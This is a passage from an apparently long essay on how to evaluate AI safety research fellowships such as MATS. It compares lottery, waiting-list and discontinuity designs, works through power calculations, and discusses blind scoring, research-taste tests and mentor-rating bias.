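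The study's second comparison is more useful to a fellowship because it tests one part of the programme. Two months in, companies could compete for a place in an "entrepreneurship school", which offered introductions, publicity and monthly half-hour meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts. Companies that scored at least 3.6 in the contest were 52 percentage points more likely to get in. Adding the school to the money and office space raised the chance of getting further funding by 21% and doubled the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8. Only 59 companies attended the school, and those that met the cutoff had more often raised money from family and friends beforehand, though adjusting for earlier funding didn't change the results. The study can't separate the effect of what founders learned from the benefit of having been chosen, a familiar problem with fellowships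 too.

The study also shows why a fellowship shouldn't rely on surveys to find out how applicants fared. A survey about how their companies had done was answered by 9% of all applicants, whereas 72% of participants answered a later survey. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee instead searched the web for every applicant.

A discontinuity design estimates the effect only for people at the cut-off. A funder deciding whether to pay for 130 places instead of 120 needs that estimate, but it may be quite wrong for the fellows mentors most wanted.

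### Drawing lots

A lottery removes the selection effect, as it did in the trials of the economics workshop and the STEM summer programmes. A fellowship can also use a lottery for only some of its places. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (Kluger and Owen, 2021) studies a compromise in which a programme admits its top applicants, rejects the bottom ones and randomises only those in the middle.

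MATS, for example, could have admitted its top 60 applicants for summer 2026 as usual and chosen the other 60 by lottery from the next 123 (the lower half of those who got offers and everyone on the waiting list). The lottery would measure the average effect across those 123 applicants. It would not measure the effect on the top 60, because no similar applicants would be turned away.

The drawback is that some of the 60 people drawn would be slightly weaker than those MATS would have picked. Suppose again that scores explain 20% of the variation in performance, and that the better half of the 123 scored half a standard deviation above the rest. Drawing at random instead of taking the better half would then lower the expected performance of those 60 fellows by about 0.11 standard deviations. The top 60 would be unaffected. Kluger and Owen also describe earlier work in which this kind of loss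 grows with the square of the width of the randomised band, so the loss would be about a quarter as large if the band were half as wide.

When some lottery winners turn down their places, the programme makes offers to people further down the waiting list. *Estimating the effect of treatments allocated by randomized waiting lists* (de Chaisemartin and Behaghel, 2015) shows that comparing everyone who ever got an offer with everyone who never did is biased, even when the order of the list is random. In its example, five applicants compete for three places, and four would accept an offer while one would refuse. The programme makes offers in random order until it has filled the places. Averaged over every possible order, 85% of the people who get an offer are willing to accept, compared with 80% of those who never get one. This is because the programme stops making offers as soon as someone takes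 the last place, so the last person to get an offer is always someone who accepts.

People who accept a fellowship are probably keener on the field than those who refuse it, so the bias would usually favour the programme. The bias is small on a long waiting list but grows as the list gets shorter. A fellowship that held a separate draw for each stream, with two or three places in each, would have many short lists. De Chaisemartin and Behaghel found 43 studies with this kind of waiting list, and 22 of them used the biased comparison.

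The simplest remedy is to analyse people by their first offer. Anyone who got an offer in the first round counts as a winner, even if they refused it, and everyone else counts as a loser, even if they got in later. Suppose 60 of the 123 win the draw, 10 of them refuse, and 10 of the 63 losers take their places. Then 83% of the winners and 16% of the losers attend, a difference of 67 points. If the winners later do 8 points better, the effect on those who attended because they won the draw is 8 divided by 0.67, or about 12 points. De Chaisemartin and Behaghel offer a more precise method that gives accepters slightly less weight, but a programme can do the simpler calculation without a statistician.

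The same rule applies to a waiting list that isn't random, like the one at MATS. If a programme moves the 20 strongest waitlisted applicants into its cohort and an evaluator counts them as fellows, the remaining 43 are a weaker comparison group and the fellowship looks better than it is.

A programme that assigns places by lottery can avoid many refusals by asking applicants to confirm, before the draw, that they would take a place. But even a perfect lottery doesn't account for displacement, because winners and losers still compete for the same jobs.

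### How many people each design needs

A study that is too small will usually find nothing, whether or not the programme works. The smallest gap between two groups that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% threshold, is approximately

2.8 × √[ p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where p is the share of people with the outcome, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

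For one MATS cohort, n₁ is 120 and n₂ is 63. Suppose about 65% of people end up working in AI safety.

1. p × (1 − p) is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275.
2. 1/120 + 1/63 is 0.0242.
3. The product is 0.0055, and its square root is 0.074.
4. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.21, or 21 percentage points.

That is larger than the effect of two years at NIH, which redirected about 15 of every 100 men who attended. A twelve-week fellowship could be well worth its cost and still have an effect too small to detect in a single cohort.

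The smallest gap a study can detect shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it, so halving that gap requires four times as many people. Getting from 21 points to 10 requires 4.3 times as many, which means five cohorts, or 600 fellows and 315 waitlisted applicants. MATS takes about 300 fellows a year, so it would need two years to admit 600.

Regression discontinuity needs many more people than a lottery does, because admission depends entirely on whether an applicant scores above a cutoff. The analyst therefore has to work out how much of the difference between admitted and rejected applicants comes from the score and how much from the programme. In a lottery, some applicants with the same score get in and others don't, so the analyst can compare them directly.

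Development Impact's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a guide by the World Bank economist David McKenzie, gives a formula for how many more people a discontinuity study needs than a randomised trial. It needs 1/(1 − r²) times as many, where r is the correlation between score and admission. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the applicants get in, r is about 0.8 and the study needs 2.75 times as many. If scores are spread evenly, it needs four times as many.

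*Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report from the US Department of Education's research institute, gives the sample sizes needed when a programme admits two people for each one it turns down. To match the precision of a randomised trial, a regression discontinuity study needs 2.46 times as many people if applicants' scores follow a bell curve, and 2.97 times as many if the scores are evenly spread. A cohort of 120 fellows and 63 waitlisted applicants is close to that two-to-one split.

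Those multiples are based on the assumption that outcomes rise in a straight line with the score. Analysts who doubt this discard the data on people far from the cut-off. Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, reanalysed four education studies and found that doing so raises the multiple to between 9 and 17.

| Design | People in one cohort | Smallest gap that one cohort can detect | Cohorts needed to detect 10 points |
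|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows against the waiting list | 120 and 63 | 21 points | 5 |
| Discontinuity, using everyone | 120 and 63 | 33 to 36 points | 11 to 13 |
| Discontinuity, using only people near the line | 120 and 63, most of them discarded | 62 to 86 points | 39 to 74 |
| Lottery for 60 places among 123 applicants | 60 and 63 | 24 points | 6 |

With three cohorts a year, the third design would take 13 to 25 years. The first needs the fewest cohorts, but its smallest detectable effect of 21 points accounts only for chance, not for the selection effect, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. The lottery can detect an effect almost as small with a third fewer people in each cohort, and it has no selection effect. Its figures assume that all the winners attend and none of the losers do. With the refusals in the earlier example, the smallest detectable effect on people who attended would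 rise from 24 points to 36.

Kluger and Owen reach a similar conclusion without assuming that outcomes change linearly with scores. A discontinuity design needs about 2.8 times as many people to estimate the effect at a single score as a design that randomises people with scores in the middle.

Pooling data from several fellowships would also help. LASR Labs takes too few people each round to learn much from its own near-miss applicants. Thomas-Walters recommends a joint analysis across programmes, which would show whether fellowships work in general but not which ones do. A joint dataset would also show which rejected applicants got into another fellowship, which happens often.

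### Changing one part of the programme

Comparing fellows with applicants who didn't get in can show whether the whole programme works, but not why. To find out why, a programme can vary one part of the fellowship among its fellows, without denying anyone a place.

The STEM summer programme trial allocated places by lottery and offered courses of different lengths. According to J-PAL, the six-week offer raised enrolment at the most competitive US colleges by 17 percentage points and the one-week offer raised it by 14. If the trial had compared only the six-week course with a control group, the researchers might have credited the effect to six weeks of teaching.

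**Contact hours.** A fellowship could give a random half of its fellows an extra hour a week with their mentor. If a mentor has two fellows, a coin toss could decide which one gets the hour, so that the two being compared share a mentor and a field. With 60 fellows in each half, a study could detect a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations in blind-scored research plans, or about 0.3 after three cohorts. The extra hours would take 720 hours of mentor time per cohort over twelve weeks. Varying research managers' hours instead would avoid this use of mentor time, but would test something slightly different.

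**Seniority.** Mentors choose their fellows, so a programme can't assign senior mentors at random. It can, however, randomly choose which fellows with junior mentors get a few hours of a senior researcher's time. Those hours could be split between project choice, the midpoint and the draft. Outside experts who don't know which fellows had the extra help could then rate the projects each group chose. Giving 60 fellows three hours each would take 180 hours of senior time.

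Comparing fellows who got an extension with those who didn't introduces selection bias, because the mentor's endorsement counts towards the decision. The sample is also small. If 75% of 120 fellows continue and MATS accepts 80% of those who apply, about 22 people apply and miss out. Even if they were identical to the 90 who continue, one cohort could detect only a gap of at least 32 percentage points in the share who end up in a safety job. A fellowship could instead randomise the length of the extension, giving 45 fellows six months and 45 fellows twelve. One cohort could still detect only a large gap, of at least 28 points, but this comparison has no selection effect and becomes more precise with every cohort.

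A programme can test two of these changes on the same fellows, as Okuyemi and colleagues did with their coaching groups. Half the fellows get the extra hour. Half of those who get it, and half of those who don't, get the senior researcher. Each comparison still uses all 120 fellows, although the study would be too small to show whether the two changes work better together.

### The argument over randomising at MATS

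Ryan Kidd of MATS argued against a lottery in the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, and it regards them, more than the fellows, as its main clients. The best mentors want only the best applicants, and Kidd considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. MATS can't make a mentor take an applicant, and trying to would drive mentors away.

That rules out a central lottery, but a mentor who would be equally happy with any of four applicants for two places could still let MATS pick two of them at random. Mentors with a clear preference would not take part, so the result would apply only to streams where the choice was close. Such cases may be common, since MATS concluded from its own data that finely ranking the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. But mentors see more than the application data, and some may be better judges than this finding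 suggests.

Kidd also pointed out that the most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. This delay is a problem for a new lottery, which would start in 2027 and produce results in 2028 or later. It matters much less for a follow-up of past applicants, since people who finished in winter 2024–25 have already had 18 months. Each stream chose its own applicants in those cohorts, so the records are messier than for summer 2026, but a rough answer is possible now.

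Kidd's most basic objection to a lottery is that AI systems may match people at most work within a few years, so every cohort counts, and giving the best mentors slightly weaker fellows could do lasting harm. Thomas-Walters replied that short timelines are a reason to study past applicants, because that doesn't make any cohort worse or force a mentor to take anyone. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection to a lottery, whose strength depends on the size of the loss. If drawing lots makes half a cohort about a tenth of a standard deviation weaker, that is a small loss for learning whether to expand, shrink or change the programme. If a few mentors really can tell which of two close applicants will do far better, the loss is larger, and those mentors should keep choosing.

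Kidd also doubted that MATS would learn much it could act on from a trial. Another participant in the discussion replied that a trial could show how the programme helps, for example by getting people more jobs but not better ones.

Some participants thought a lottery would be unfair to a strong applicant who loses. One suggestion was to announce the rules in advance and give the losers a certificate saying they had passed selection. The certificate would also improve the study, because employers could see that both winners and losers had passed. Any remaining gap between the two groups would then come more from the training and the mentor than from the prestige of having been chosen.

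### If most of the impact comes from a few people

All the designs that compare people near the cut-off have another problem. Someone who has worked on selection at ML4Good said that a course for 15 people is run mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 together. This was a rough impression, but if it's right, comparing the 15th and 16th applicants leaves out the people who matter most to the course's results.

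Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme, so its effect may be largest near the cut-off. But even a small effect can be worth a lot if the person's career is important enough. Suppose the top three fellows each do work worth ten times that of an ordinary fellow, and the programme only brings them into the field six months sooner. That is worth five years of ordinary work each, or 15 in total. Suppose it also raises the other 12 fellows' chance of a ten-year career in the field by 15 percentage points. That is worth 1.5 years each, or 18 in total. On these made-up numbers, nearly half of the programme's value comes from the top three, and a study of applicants near the cut-off would miss it.

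No lottery that MATS would accept can measure the effect on the top three, because applicants that strong all get in. The only people of similar strength who didn't attend are those who turned down an offer. They are worth following, but many will have refused because they had a better option, so they may do well for reasons unrelated to the programme. An evaluator may have to look at each of the very best fellows separately and ask what other offers they had in the month they accepted, what they would otherwise have worked on, and who would have supervised them.

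## What to record at the start, at the end and later

A fellowship has to collect some facts at the time, from fellows and from whichever applicants it plans to compare them with. These include how well a person designs experiments in their first week and what they would do if the fellowship turned them down. An evaluator can look up a person's job years later, but by then it is too late to find out these things.

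Each way in which a mentor might help a fellow would show up in a different record at a different date:

| What may change | What to record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Research skill | A short research proposal written alone, which two outsiders score blind | First and last week |
| Research taste | Choices between other people's proposals, and predictions of the fellow's own results | Choices in the first and last week, predictions throughout |
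| Sponsorship | References and introductions from the mentor, and whom the employer would otherwise have hired | Weekly during the fellowship, and within a month of each hire |
| Career direction | What the applicant will do if rejected, then the content and start date of each job | On the application form, then 12 and 24 months after the admission decision |
| Independence | Who chose the question of the latest project, and whether it needed the mentor | Last week, then 12 and 24 months after the admission decision |

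### Scoring research skill blind

In the boot-camp study, Feldon and colleagues had students' solo writing scored blind. An earlier study found that this kind of measure can detect change within one academic year. That study, *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (Feldon, Peugh and colleagues, 2011), compared graduate students who only did research with others who also taught. The 95 students wrote proposals in early autumn and again in late spring, and those who taught ended up better at some of the skills. According to Stockholm University's *Teaching makes graduate students become better researchers*, everyone got the same instructions and a summary of the scoring criteria, so nobody lost marks for leaving out a section they hadn't heard of.

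A fellowship could do it like this:

1. In the first week, each fellow gets one of two research questions at random and half a day to write a two-page proposal, in a room and without AI tools. In the last week each fellow gets the other question. If one question is easier, the difference cancels out across the group.
2. A staff member removes names and dates and shuffles the early and late proposals together. Otherwise scorers who expect fellows to improve may see improvement.
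3. Two researchers from outside the programme both score a few practice proposals, compare notes, revise the scoring guide and try again. Two graders of undergraduate lab reports did this in *A course-based undergraduate research experience examining neurodegeneration in Drosophila melanogaster*, with two practice rounds.
4. The researchers then score everything separately, skill by skill (framing a hypothesis, choosing controls, using earlier work), and the fellowship averages their scores.

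For 120 fellows, at 20 minutes a reading, this takes 160 hours of scoring.

The target for agreement between scorers is an intraclass correlation of at least 0.75, which Feldon's scorers reached on every skill. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between scorers. In *Social predictors of doctoral student mental health and well-being*, scorers rated 12 skills in papers by fifth-year students and reached 0.82 to 0.97.

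When scorers agree poorly, real gains are harder to detect. If the averaged scores have a reliability of 0.75, a true difference of half a standard deviation between two groups shows up as about 0.43 standard deviations, and a study needs a third more fellows to detect it than it would with perfect scoring. At a reliability of 0.4, it needs two and a half times as many as perfect scoring would. Adding scorers raises reliability slowly. If two scorers give a reliability of 0.6, a fellowship would need four of the same quality to reach 0.75, so it is usually cheaper to train the first two properly.

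MATS already has reviewers score a research plan from each fellow. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the scores had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, and almost no correlation with whether the fellow later published. But fellows develop these plans on a mentor's project, sometimes as part of a team, so the scores are little help in judging what a fellow can do alone. MATS also scored only the finished plan, so it couldn't measure improvement. A solo proposal avoids both problems, though nobody has shown that it predicts a fellow's later work. A fellowship should check whether it does on its first two cohorts before treating the scores as a goal.

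### Could fellows take the TASTE test?

Two trained scorers can agree on whether a proposal has a proper control condition, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that researchers agree little on whether a project is worth four months of someone's time.

Baig and colleagues built a test in which an AI model sees 92 pairs of short proposals for safety experiments and has to pick the one in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote the proposals. Ten researchers recruited through MATS and Constellation scored 135 of the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers who had scored the same two proposals agreed on which was better 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements made with strong confidence.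 Baig and colleagues then kept pairs that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. On the final 92 pairs, other researchers' scores matched the confident researcher's preference 77% of the time.

The starting figure was low partly because the proposals were closer in quality than a batch from real applicants would be. One model had written them all, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out weaker ones.

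Fellows could take this test. It uses 50 different proposals of about 280 words each, and a fellow would need five hours at six minutes per proposal, the time the researchers had for solo reading. Baig and colleagues share the test with safety researchers on request. A fellowship could split the pairs into two sets, with half its fellows taking one set first and half taking the other first. It would have to drop some pairs to keep the same proposal from appearing in both sets, because a proposal can be in up to ten pairs.

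One person's TASTE score would mean very little. Chance can move a score on 92 pairs by about ten percentage points either way. With 46 pairs at the start of the fellowship and 46 at the end, a fellow's measured gain could be off by nearly 20 points. Across 120 fellows these errors mostly average out, and a mean gain of three or four points would be detectable. So TASTE could help to evaluate a programme, but a mentor shouldn't use it to decide who gets an extension.

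It is less clear what a gain in score would mean. The answers counted as right are the opinions of people with six months to four years of experience in safety research, and a fellow who has just finished the longest MATS extension has more experience than the least experienced of them. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers. A fellow who disagrees with the researchers and is right loses marks. Fellows whose scores rise might have better judgement, or might have learned what people in Berkeley currently like. Even the second would be of some use to a physicist who arrives knowing nobody in the field.

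In the discussion transcripts, 23% of the 129 disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, 21% from different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility, and 17% from someone misreading the proposal. Some of a fellow's improvement on the test could therefore come from more careful reading.

The 77% is also the wrong benchmark for a fellow who works alone, because it comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a partner. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* made the same objection to comparing it with the scores of the AI models, the best of which got 60%. An author agreed in reply that it would be more precise to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes in total on each proposal, and doubted that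 this was enough for a considered opinion.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste by results instead of opinions. It gives the person or model being tested a fixed research problem and a coding agent that runs whatever experiments they ask for. By its definition, someone who matches an expert's score with half the computing has twice the taste. Twenty-four experts set the standard on eight tasks. Each attempt can use 40 hours on a high-end chip and last five days, which is too much to ask of every fellow twice. The test also leaves out choosing a problem, which is the part of research that fellows practise least.

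A list of predictions is a record based on results that takes less work to keep. Before each main experiment, the fellow and the mentor separately write down the probability that it will work. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the experiment works and 0 if it fails. Someone who says 80% gets 0.04 if the experiment works and 0.64 if it fails, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. If the fellow's average penalty starts well above the mentor's and the two converge by week ten, the fellow has learned something about which experiments work. Because both predict the same experiments, a fellow can't look good by picking safe ones.

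MATS has its own test of research taste, in which applicants assess an invented research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that research streams ranked 47% of top-tier scorers as candidates for a place, compared with 12% of bottom-tier scorers. The streams had asked for the test and apparently saw the results, so their rankings are not independent evidence that the test works. MATS could get independent evidence by comparing the scores of the fellows it admitted in summer 2026 with how their research went.

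Scores on the two halves of the test have a correlation of 0.64, according to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*. MATS suggests dropping one half to save applicants' time, which is reasonable for admissions. But a single half would be worse at measuring change, because its reliability is only 0.64, compared with about 0.78 for the whole test by the usual formula.

### Why mentor ratings are not enough

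Mentors see more of a fellow's work than anyone else, and their ratings take almost no effort to collect. MATS asks each mentor for four scores: skill in the research area, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted average that captures as much as possible of the variation in all four. That average would capture about 25% of the variation if the scores were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. In four cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows, it captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69%.

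Given these percentages, the four scores have an average pairwise correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which the mentor's overall impression influences every answer. Good fellows may really be good at everything, but there is no obvious reason why someone who writes better experiments should also care more about the mission. Mentors do distinguish a little between the questions. If the scores reflected only a general impression, each component after the first would capture 10% to 13% of the variation, but the second captures 21% to 23%. MATS plays this down, and a comparison between cohorts couldn't rely on it, but it suggests that mentors might give more specific information if they were asked more specific questions.

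This is a serious problem for a study of mechanisms. If a fellowship gave some fellows extra hours on experimental design and their mentors then scored them higher on everything, nobody could tell whether the fellows had become better at design or the mentors had come to like them more.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a coding test that MATS used for three cohorts. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant, choosing the one with the higher score would have identified the admitted applicant 70% to 78% of the time. Among admitted applicants, however, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. MATS concludes that the test should count for less in admissions. That may be right, but the correlations could be weak because the test is useless or because the ratings are uninformative. They also cover only people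 who got in, which hides some of the test's value, and with only 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort, a true correlation of about 0.1 would be easy to miss.

MATS also found that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, while the way it chose fellows changed. Either the fellows were equally good each time or mentors graded them against what they had come to expect, so a programme can't use an average that hardly moves to judge whether it is getting better.

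Even disinterested supervisors disagree when they rate the same person. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which covers 132 samples from ordinary workplaces, found a correlation of 0.65 between two supervisors' ratings. It would be worse to have fellows rate themselves instead of using mentors' ratings, since *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, another meta-analysis, found a correlation of only 0.22 between workers' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings of them.

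A fellowship can keep the ratings and add a second reader from another stream, who spends an hour reading the fellow's draft and half an hour talking with the fellow. It can also ask mentors about specific events rather than the fellow's general qualities. For example, it can ask which decision the fellow got right when the mentor was wrong, or how many of the last three experiments the fellow designed.

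### Defining "working on AI safety" before looking

The share of alumni who work on AI safety depends heavily on who counts, and an evaluator who decides this after seeing the results will be tempted to choose a generous definition. Under one workable definition, a person counts if, on the follow-up date, they have a paid job or a grant of six months or more in which they spend at least half their working time on work whose main stated purpose is to reduce risks from AI.

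Some cases will still be hard to classify, such as a security engineer at an AI company, a doctoral student with a safety topic or someone on a second fellowship. The evaluator can give each type its own code, post the dated coding scheme online before anyone looks at the fellows' profiles, and report the share with and without these cases.

To keep the coding blind, one person copies the job title, employer and job description for every fellow and comparison applicant, leaving out their earlier career. Two other people then code the entries separately. The coders should also guess which people were fellows. If they are right much more often than chance would predict given the group sizes, the blinding has failed.

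Simple agreement overstates how well coders agree, because two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders each put 65 of 100 people in AI safety and agree on 85 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.85 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.67. The graders of lab reports reached 0.71 on a similar measure. The two coders would need to agree on 87 people to match that, and if they can't, the definition is probably too vague.

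Follow-up has to happen after the same length of time for everyone, because earlier cohorts have had longer to publish. That period should start at the admission decision, since rejected applicants have no other starting point.

Twelve months is long enough for some effects on employment to show. Athey (2026) tested two programmes for women in Poland who wanted to move into technology, assigning places at random because too many had applied. After a year, a mentoring programme that mainly widened participants' networks had raised employment in technology by 15 percentage points, and a programme in which they built evidence of their skills had raised it by 11. But an alignment fellow with a long extension may still be on it after a year. The 18 months that Thomas-Walters proposed is only just late enough for the longest MATS extensions, so 24 is safer for the main comparison. Recording the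 month each job began, rather than only whether someone has one, lets an evaluator see later whether the comparison group caught up.

The application form also needs to ask what applicants will do in the next year if they don't get a place, and which offers they already have. Applicants may guess wrong, but they answer before they know the result, so a good experience on the fellowship can't bias their answers.

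### Counting blog posts and later projects

Each piece of research should count once, under its most developed form, so a post that became a preprint and then a workshop paper is one item. Counting only papers would miss research that appears only on forums, and counting every post would give higher totals to people who split one result into five posts. Announcements and link posts don't count.

The number of papers and posts matters less than the quality of the best ones, so the evaluator could ask each person to name up to two pieces, put them all in the same format, and have outside readers score them blind. When checking whether others have built on the work, the evaluator should leave out anything that the person or their mentor contributed to. Upvotes are a poor measure because they depend on the subject and how well known the author already is. Some people post under a pseudonym, so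 the application form should ask for account names. Otherwise rejected applicants, who have less reason to answer emails later, will seem to have written less than they did.

In *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019) measure independence by whether a former supervisor is still central to a researcher's coauthor network and whether the researcher has moved on to new topics. They developed this measure because simpler rules are easy to get round. The European Research Council, for example, looks for at least one paper without the doctoral supervisor, and a supervisor who knows that can leave their name off one.

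Van den Besselaar and Sandström's method for measuring independence fails when all of a person's coauthors belong to a single group, as they will for a fellow with one paper. At 12 and 24 months, it is more useful to ask the fellow and one collaborator, separately, who chose the question of the latest project and whether the project would have gone ahead without the fellowship mentor. Everyone should get the same wording, since evaluators in research cited by van den Besselaar and Sandström often considered women dependent on their supervisors and men independent, even when the men had followed their supervisors' line of work.

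### Whom the employer would otherwise have hired

Fellows see little of the help their mentors give behind the scenes, so a research manager can ask the mentor each week about references and introductions and note what came of them. Questionnaires can add the fellow's side. A review for the National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019) found 35 ways of assessing mentoring relationships in science. One of the better-supported, the 29-question Mentorship Functions Scale, separates career support, which includes sponsorship, from personal support. General satisfaction is a weaker measure because attitudes change faster than anything else mentoring affects and can improve without any effect on a career.

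None of this shows whether the field gained a researcher. Only the employer knows who came second. Within a month of hiring a fellow, the hiring manager could answer one question:

*If this person had not been available, what would you most likely have done?*

- Hired someone about as good
- Hired someone clearly weaker
- Left the post empty for at least six months
- Not created the post

Suppose a fellowship places 40 people in jobs. Without the fellowship, 22 of those jobs would have gone to someone about as good, 10 to someone clearly weaker, and 8 would have stayed empty for at least six months. The placement figure counts all 40 equally, but the fellowship made little difference in the first 22, and in the next 10 the gain is only the difference between the fellow and the weaker candidate.

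Managers like to think they chose well, so they will probably exaggerate how much better the fellow was than the runner-up. The evaluator can ask them the same question about recent hires who never did a fellowship. If their answers are the same for both groups, fellows are no harder to replace than other hires. It is even better to ask what happened to the runner-up, who may have found another safety job a month later. If the fellow's mentor did the hiring, someone else on the panel should answer.

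### Signs that the records have gone wrong

Drop-out can raise a group's average score even if nobody learns anything. Suppose 100 fellows average 50 points on their first proposal, and the 20 weakest, who averaged 40, never write the second. The other 80 averaged 52.5 on the first, so the group's average rises by 2.5 points even if their scores don't change. Lower first scores among people who skip the final round are a sign of this problem. The remedy is to compare each person only with their own first score and to report how many people are missing. Feldon's team paid the doctoral students in its study $400 a year to keep taking part. A fellowship can set aside a paid afternoon in the last week for its fellows to write the second proposal, but it will have to pay the applicants it turned down to write theirs.

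Once fellows know what a test looks like, mentors will start to prepare them for it. Scores will then rise on the parts that people can rehearse, such as the layout of a proposal, and stay flat on the rest. Including a few pairs or questions that nobody outside the evaluation has seen will show whether fellows have improved beyond what they rehearsed. Baig and colleagues found that AI models given examples of earlier ratings often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A fellow could easily learn the same thing about a mentor.

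AI tools can also do the test for the fellow. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing them on its taste test, and their average score was 64.2, about the same as the top tier's 64.4. Human readers offer little protection against this. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round for projects at the Anthropic Fellows Program. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last, and none of the people choosing noticed that a model had written them. A fellowship that lets fellows use their usual tools on the test should keep the model version the same throughout. Otherwise, gains from a better model in week twelve will look like improvement in the fellow's own skill.

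Definitions and standards drift without anyone deciding to change them. To detect this, coders should get 30 profiles from earlier rounds each year, unmarked and mixed in with the new ones, and their answers should be compared with the earlier ones. Scorers need the same check. *Does the Medium Matter?*, a study of medical students' essays, included a sample essay that the researchers regarded as excellent, and three scorers who had never seen it gave it an average of 19.5 out of 20. If a proposal planted in this way scored well in spring and poorly in autumn, the scorers' standards would have changed.

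Most of the people who can rate a fellow have a stake in the rating. Mentors want extensions for the people they work with, staff want a good figure for the next funding application, and alumni may feel grateful. Bias would show up as a gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings of the same work. If mentors rate their own fellows' drafts a point higher than readers from other streams do, and the gap is widest just before extension decisions, the evaluator should use the outside scores. The evaluator should also have a job that doesn't depend on the result and, before the data come in, sign an agreement to publish whatever they find.
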